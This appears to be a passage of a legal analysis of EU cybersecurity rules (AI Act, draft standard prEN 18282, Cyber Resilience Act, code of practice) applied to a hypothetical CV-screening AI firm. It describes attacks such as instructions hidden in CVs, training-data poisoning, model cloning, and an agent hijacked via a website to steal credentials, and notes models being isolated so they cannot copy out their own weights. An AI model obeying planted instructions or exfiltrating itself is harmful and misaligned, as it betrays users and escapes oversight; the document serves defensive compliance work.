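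The CV firm got both its serving framework and its language model free of charge, but only the framework's maintainers are exempt from having to reach a written agreement with the firm. The model's developer is not, and it is unclear how such an agreement would work for a file anyone can download. A developer might put the security information in its licence and argue that the licence is the agreement.

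Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists another exemption, in Article 53(2), which frees developers of many open models from a separate duty to document their models for the companies that build on them. The same developer may therefore be exempt from giving the CV firm documentation under Article 53 but still have to agree to provide much the same information under Article 25.

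### Models with systemic risk

The Act has separate security rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models that match the most advanced ones in capability and could cause serious harm across the EU. In the wording given by Mishcon de Reya, Article 55(1)(d) requires their developers to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, more than two years before Article 15 will apply to the CV firm.

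Article 15 applies to a finished system in a particular use, and infrastructure is mentioned only in a recital, not in the article itself. Article 55(1)(d) explicitly covers both the model and the infrastructure, and applies even if nobody has built a high-risk system on the model. This is mainly because the model could be stolen. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that someone who obtains the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so protection in a finished product would come too late.

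A developer that rents its data centre also seems to have this duty, since Article 55(1)(d) doesn't depend on who owns the building. It would have to choose a cloud company with good physical security and get the necessary commitments in a contract. It can't leave the job of providing a controlled network to someone else, as Ray's maintainers do.

This doesn't make the developer responsible for the CV firm's servers. Protecting the developer's own machines is useful mainly before an open-weight model is released, when an intruder could tamper with the model that others will later download.

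### Three disclaimers

Suppose volunteers publish a free, open-source serving framework with a notice that users are responsible for security. The notice largely matches the AI Act. The framework isn't an AI system by itself, so Article 15 doesn't apply to its maintainers, and Article 25(4) exempts them from the written agreement. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, has its own rules.

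The maintainers' notice doesn't protect the CV firm. If the framework has no password, the firm has to add one, put a proxy in front of the framework or choose another framework. The firm also can't expect the maintainers to help it prove compliance, so free software may cost it more in testing than it saves in licence fees.

The exemption depends on what the supplier provides and on what terms. A company that develops an open-source tool and also sells a hosted version would probably need a written agreement with its hosted customers. Under Article 2(12), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act generally doesn't apply to open-source AI systems unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems. A company that gave away a finished open-source CV-screening program would therefore still have to meet Article 15.

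Another company sells the CV firm a program that extracts text from PDFs, under a contract that says the supplier has no responsibility for cybersecurity. The supplier doesn't have to make its program meet Article 15, because that requirement applies to the firm's whole system. Depending on national contract law, that clause may limit what the firm can recover from the supplier after an attack.

But the supplier can't use the disclaimer to avoid Article 25(4). The firm needs to know how the program handles damaged or malicious files and whether it extracts invisible text, which hidden instructions often depend on. The firm may also need access to test both. If it learns that the program extracts invisible text, the firm can remove that text. If the supplier won't provide this information, the firm should probably find another supplier, because the authorities can still hold the firm responsible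 for the finished system.

**A complete high-risk system.** Like its suppliers, the CV firm writes in its terms that cybersecurity is outside the scope of its product. Articles 15 and 16 make the firm responsible for the system's security despite this disclaimer, and Article 13 requires its instructions to describe the level of security it has tested. Telling employers to secure their own networks would be an especially weak response, because the model runs on machines that the firm rents.

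The case is closer if an employer runs the software on its own servers. The firm's instructions for use can then require an isolated network, and the employer has to follow them, but that requirement still has to be part of a reasonably secure design. After two campaigns against exposed Ray clusters, it would be hard to argue that a product with no authentication is appropriate to the risks just because its manual mentions a firewall. The browser attack on developers' laptops showed that a firewall may not be enough even when the operator follows the manual.

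An employer can also be partly at fault. If its recruiter shares a password with one of the firm's rivals, the employer may have violated the instructions and its contract. The firm might recover money from the employer, but it would still have to show the authorities that its own measures, such as query limits, were appropriate.

### Agents

Lawmakers wrote the Act before AI agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its rules fit agents poorly. Article 15 requires accuracy, for instance, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance must balance competing aims and may have no single correct answer. On security, they argue that the duties of companies closer to deployment reflect traditional product risks rather than how attackers exploit agents. In one of their examples, attackers hid instructions in a website and got Google's Antigravity coding agent to steal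 a user's credentials and code.

The list in Article 15(5) fits that attack awkwardly. An input that makes a model "make a mistake" naturally describes a picture that fools a classifier, but a hijacked agent may carry out the attacker's task without making any mistake. The first sentence of Article 15(5) fits much better, because the attacker has altered what the agent does. If the agent is a high-risk system, its provider therefore has a duty to make it resist such attacks, but the Act gives little guidance on how. The list mentions none of the main protections, such as narrow permissions, sandboxes and human approval.

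Article 9 partly fills this gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to find and address risks throughout the system's life, so a provider that learns of a new way to hijack its agent has to reconsider its defences even if the attack isn't on any list. Gardhouse and colleagues call Article 9 "a partial corrective" in discussing agents' reliability, and the same reasoning applies to security.

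They also note that Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Whether an agent can send email without approval is a design choice, so the provider has to consider it. Harm from an unforeseen interaction between the agent and other companies' systems may fall outside the article. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 applies to the many agents that aren't high-risk systems.

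Deployers often have the most control over what a hijacked agent can reach, because they choose its tools and accounts. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the Act nevertheless places comparatively few obligations on deployers. Suppose an employer connects an agent version of the CV system to its entire mailbox. If the provider's instructions forbid this, the employer breaches Article 26. If they don't mention mailboxes, the employer may not have breached the Act, unless the connection counts as a substantial modification and makes the employer the provider.

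## How compliance with the EU rules is shown

Before the CV firm sells a system under the new rules, it has to document that the system meets Article 15. For CV screening, as for most uses on the AI Act's list, the provider assesses its own system and doesn't need an outside inspector's approval. It writes the technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the label for products that meet the EU's rules. The authorities may ask to see the documents later, probably after something has gone wrong.

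The firm therefore has to decide for itself what an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity is. Official standards, another EU law on product security and, in theory, certificates can give it some help, but none is sure to cover its whole system. If the firm sells only an online service, the biggest gap is in conventional security.

### Presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are the usual aid for showing compliance. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission described such companies as "automatically deemed compliant".

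A firm that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply, but only with the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission's request for the AI standards puts it. An authority can also rebut the presumption by showing that a particular system is insecure. The main benefit to the firm is that, if a hidden instruction gets past its defences, the authority must explain why following the standard wasn't enough. Without a standard, the firm has to defend each design decision itself.

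Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use one must describe its own solutions in the technical documentation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, allows small and medium-sized companies to do this on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

The first AI Act standard was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its citation in the *Official Journal* to 14 October. The standard covers the procedures a provider needs under Article 17, but a firm that follows it still has to show separately that its product can resist an attack.

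### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

The standard meant for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC issued as a draft in May 2026. It takes a provider through a fixed sequence. For the CV firm, this might look as follows:

1. The firm describes the relevant circumstances, including what the system is for, where it runs and which parts need protection. It would note that strangers write the CVs and that the ranking affects who gets an interview.
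2. It looks for AI-specific vulnerabilities, such as a model that can mistake text in a CV for an instruction.
3. It identifies threats that could exploit them, such as an applicant who hides a line of text in a PDF.
4. It estimates how likely and how harmful each attack would be, and decides which risks it can accept.
5. It chooses measures against the rest.
6. It tests the system and compares the results with its acceptance criteria.
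7. It documents all of this and puts what employers need to know into the instructions for use.

The draft doesn't create a separate risk management system. The results go into the one that providers already need under Article 9.

The fifth step is the most detailed. For each attack listed in Article 15(5), the draft has separate clauses on five goals, which are the five verbs in the article itself. Suppose the firm is worried about a recruiter who plants dishonest grades in the fine-tuning data:

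| Goal | What the firm might do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Give every recruiter a separate login and have a second person grade a sample of CVs |
| Detect | Compare models trained with and without each recruiter's grades |
| Respond | Return to an earlier model while it investigates |
| Resolve | Delete the dishonest grades and fine-tune again |
| Control | Advise employers to read some low-ranked CVs, so that a biased model doesn't decide alone |

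CEN-CENELEC use "control" here only for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time, whereas security engineers normally use it for any protective measure.

Hidden instructions are harder to fit into this scheme. The firm can prevent some of them, detect others and limit the harm they do, but nobody knows how to fix the underlying weakness. The draft allows for this by stating that no provider can eliminate all risks and that some techniques aren't mature enough for every kind of system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is realistic, but a firm that assesses itself also decides whether its own justification is adequate, and an authority may not read that justification until after an attack.

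CEN-CENELEC's draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15(5) doesn't name. But it covers threats to generative AI in a single short clause, without separate clauses for the five goals. Its detailed clauses on adversarial examples don't fit the CV firm's case well, because the draft defines those examples as inputs with a "small perturbation", and a hidden paragraph of instructions isn't small. The definition of model evasion fits better, because it covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The draft also counts the poisoning of data that a system retrieves while running, whereas the Act mentions only the training data set.

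The draft is supposed to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. These would help the firm a lot, since it has no official figure for how often a planted instruction may succeed. Any such figure would depend on the attackers used in the test, as do the attack rates that developers publish. But the draft's testing requirements include a clause on what testers assume the attacker knows, which should at least make results easier to compare.

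#### What the standard leaves out

According to CEN-CENELEC, conventional security requirements for the supporting infrastructure "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document".

This sentence limits only what the standard covers and does not reduce the provider's duties under Article 15. It does look a lot like a tool maker's security disclaimer, and a supplier might cite it as official support for one. The draft's definition of a cybersecurity risk includes threats that exploit the infrastructure, so a firm could discover in the fourth step that a stranger can reach its server and then find no measure against this in the fifth.

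As a result, if the firm followed the standard, it would at most be presumed to comply with the Act's requirements on AI-specific attacks. It would have to show by other means that its logins, updates and network settings are secure enough. An annex to the draft standard sets out which of the Act's requirements it aims to cover.

The split is sensible because standards on conventional security already exist, and a committee that rewrote them for AI would waste time and might contradict them. But even a good standard gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission has cited it for that purpose.

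#### When the standard will be ready

The presumption of conformity doesn't exist yet for any part of Article 15(5). A CEN-CENELEC record gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for submitting the draft standard prEN 18282 to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The draft was submitted on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. In Germany, it was open for public comment until 15 July.

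The results of the enquiry do not appear to be public. *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the document as still under development. The most recent forecast, from June, is for publication on 12 January 2027.

The forecast may depend on skipping the formal vote that would normally follow the enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip this vote if its enquiry result is positive. Reviewers' comments can then be addressed only in the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, providers could receive a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

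The Commission would still have to review and cite the standard. It cited EN 18286 about two and a half months after CEN-CENELEC announced publication. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would provide a presumption of conformity by about the end of March 2027, eight months before Article 15 applies to CV screening. That would leave the firm enough time to use the standard, but this draft has been late before.

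### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, the other EU law that can help, applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, who develops a product or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other duties will apply from 11 December 2027.

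Annex I sets out the essential requirements in two parts. Part I covers the product, which must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, encryption or similar protection for its data, and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Part II covers the manufacturer's processes. The manufacturer must list the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and give outsiders a way to report them. It must normally keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years.

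#### How one declaration can serve two laws

A CV-screening program that employers install on their own computers would be both a product with digital elements and a high-risk AI system. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act saves its maker from having to prove cybersecurity twice. The product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15 on three conditions:

- The product meets Part I of Annex I.
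- The manufacturer's processes meet Part II.
- The declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The Digital Omnibus added a matching rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3). Under the text in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a qualifying system "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

Article 42(3) requires the system to meet the conditions in Article 12, including the third, so secure software is not automatically secure AI. According to recital 19 of the Omnibus, lawmakers wanted to make the existing rule easier to find without changing how the two laws work together. The recital adds that the rule applies only to the extent that the declaration covers the requirements of Article 15.

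According to Recital 77 of the AI Act, a manufacturer that assesses the risks of a high-risk AI system under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Where relevant, it should also consider risks to fundamental rights. For a program that ranks CVs, these include the risk that a manipulated ranking unfairly denies someone an interview.

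Suppose the CV firm's declaration covers passwords, encryption and updates but leaves out hidden instructions. The firm would fail the third condition, because a declaration that omits an obvious AI-specific vulnerability doesn't demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. This is true even if a recital creates no duties, because the third condition is in the text of Article 12.

The firm could therefore combine the two routes, using Annex I for conventional security and prEN 18282 for the AI-specific part of the same declaration. It would still have to show accuracy and robustness separately, because Article 12 covers only cybersecurity.

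The AI Act's rules for CV screening start to apply nine days before the requirements in Annex I, so it is unclear whether a provider could use this route during those nine days.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes a standard, published on 18 November 2026, that sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of its life. More than 30 further standards are in preparation, many with detailed requirements for particular kinds of product.

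#### Selling a tool without authentication

The Cyber Resilience Act is a much bigger problem for the tool makers' argument than the AI Act. For example, a company might charge a licence fee for a serving framework that accepts requests from anyone who can reach it unless the customer turns on authentication, and warn customers in the manual to use a trusted network.

Annex I requires products to have a "secure by default configuration" and suitable mechanisms, such as authentication, to protect against unauthorised access. Manufacturers must also limit the ways an attacker could reach the product. A framework that accepts connections on every network interface by default would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

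The company would probably have to ship the framework with authentication on and let customers turn it off. It could argue that a login adds little on an isolated network, because these requirements apply "where applicable" and on the basis of its own risk assessment. But that assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, and after the attacks on Ray, a manufacturer can hardly claim that it could not foresee customers putting such a tool on the open internet.

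As an exception, the manufacturer of a tailor-made product can agree on other settings with a business customer. For example, a bank that orders a special version for its sealed network could do without the login. A standard product sold on the same terms to every buyer wouldn't qualify.

The rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities may also make "disputed" labels in vulnerability catalogues matter less. The legal definition depends on whether an attacker could use the weakness under practical conditions, so a vendor can't settle the question by calling a missing login a design choice.

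Old versions will remain a problem because products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 need to meet Annex I only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duty already covers them.

#### Free software and its stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish a serving framework and earn nothing from it can leave authentication off. A company that charges for the same framework, or otherwise makes money from supplying it, is a manufacturer and isn't allowed to leave authentication off.

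Open-source stewards fall between the two. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. It must have a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in development. It doesn't have to meet Annex I or add a CE mark, and the authorities can't fine it.

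This is a reasonable compromise, since a foundation can encourage hundreds of volunteers to turn authentication on but can't order them to. However, it means the law may allow a missing password in a free tool but not in a paid one, even though an attacker can exploit both equally easily.

The difference matters less once somebody builds the free tool into a product. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, including free ones, and the finished product has to be secure by default. If the CV firm sells a program that contains the volunteers' framework, it has to add a password under this law too. It also has to report any vulnerability it finds in the framework to the maintainers.

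### Cybersecurity certificates

Article 42(2) of the AI Act offers a third route to showing compliance. A high-risk system with a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 that the certificate or statement covers. The scheme must come under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and a reference to it must be published in the *Official Journal*.

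This route doesn't seem usable yet. The first EU scheme, EUCC, began operating in February 2025 and is based on the Common Criteria, a long-established method for evaluating products such as smart cards. It could provide evidence about a secure chip or network equipment, but it wasn't designed to test whether a language model resists poisoning or hidden instructions. A planned scheme for cloud services stalled for years, largely over whether to require protection against access by foreign governments. Even that scheme would have certified only the machines running the CV firm's model, not the model itself.

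Private and international certificates create no presumption of compliance under Article 42(2), because they aren't issued under an EU scheme. For example, a cloud company may have a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security. The CV firm can still include that certificate in its documentation as evidence that the data centre is well run.

### The code of practice for the most powerful models

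No harmonised standard exists for the Article 55 duties of developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the AI Act lets them rely on a code of practice to show compliance. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Following it is weaker evidence than following a cited standard, because codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to recital 41 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The recital confirms that developers may rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, where it presumably means Article 55(2).

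#### Attackers, weights and insiders

The code's security commitment requires each developer to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the developer should expect given what its models can do. This minimum is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. The code doesn't explicitly require protection against the most capable state hackers, although a developer whose model would interest them should presumably expect them.

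Much of the commitment concerns weights that the developer hasn't released, and the measures for protecting them are mostly conventional. The developer has to keep a register of the devices and places that hold the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and restrict access to the people and software that need it. It also has to make the internal programs that can read the weights harder to misuse, for example by limiting how much data they can send out.

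The code's measures against insider threats include training staff to recognise suspicious colleagues and running background checks on people who could obtain the model weights. The code also treats models as possible insiders. Developers should isolate models to stop them copying their own weights out, and check training data for signs of tampering. Outside security reviews and simulated attacks test whether the protections work. A developer can replace many of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective.

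The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, and it stops applying to any model once the developer publishes the weights. These exemptions make sense for preventing theft, but they mean the commitment gives the CV firm no continuing protection for its open-weight model.

The firm doesn't take on these duties by adapting the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model usually becomes a provider of such a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand CVs takes far less computing power than that.

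#### Signatories and checks

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and some smaller companies had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the security commitment. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers had signed. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55, but it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

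Signing is a promise, and outsiders can check little of what the signatory does afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that compliance with the most demanding obligations is shown by developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The CV firm's self-assessment has the same weakness, but far fewer people would be harmed if it were wrong.

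In November 2026, the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, as Uuk also reports. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices in response. Both companies had signed the code more than a year earlier, so signing evidently doesn't exempt a company from further questions.

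### What remains uncovered in the CV-screening system

How the firm delivers its product strongly affects how much of its system it can cover. The table assumes that the Commission cites prEN 18282 in roughly its present form. It leaves out certificates, which the firm can't yet get, and the code of practice, which doesn't apply to the firm.

| Part of the system | prEN 18282 | Cyber Resilience Act, if employers install the program | Cyber Resilience Act, if the firm sells only an online service |
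|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, default settings and updates | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Flaws in the serving framework | Not covered | Covered, as part of the firm's product | Not covered |
| The servers and network | Not covered | Mostly not covered, because the employer runs them | Not covered |
| Poisoned data or a backdoored model | Covered | Covered if the declaration addresses it | Not covered |
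| Instructions hidden in a CV | Covered, mainly by the short clause on generative AI | Covered if the declaration addresses them | Not covered |
| Cloning the model through queries | Covered | Covered if the declaration addresses it | Not covered |

The last column applies to the firm as it operates now, because employers don't install anything. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, and a service that customers use only through a browser generally isn't a product. The firm therefore can't use Article 42(3), however secure its servers are.

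The result would change if the firm gave employers a small program that collected CVs from their computers and sent them to the server for ranking. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for it. The European Commission's example is a cloud service for managing a smart lock. The firm's ranking software would then be part of the product, and the firm could use one declaration for both laws. The rented machines probably wouldn't become part of the product, because the cloud company designed them for customers in general, but the firm would have to consider them in its risk assessment.

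This distinction is strange because a firm that runs everything on servers it rents has more control over security than one that ships a program to employers, yet the first firm has no route to a presumption for conventional security. Lawmakers excluded online services partly because another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, sets security rules for cloud companies and many other businesses. But NIS2 generally exempts small companies, and complying with it wouldn't create a presumption under the AI Act anyway. Data protection law does apply to the firm, since CVs are personal data, and it requires appropriate security, but it doesn't create a presumption for Article 15 either.

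None of this reduces what the firm has to do under Article 15. It still has to explain in its technical documentation how it controls access, installs updates and isolates the serving framework. It could voluntarily follow the new principles for the Cyber Resilience Act or get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. An authority would probably find either persuasive, but wouldn't have to presume that the firm complies.
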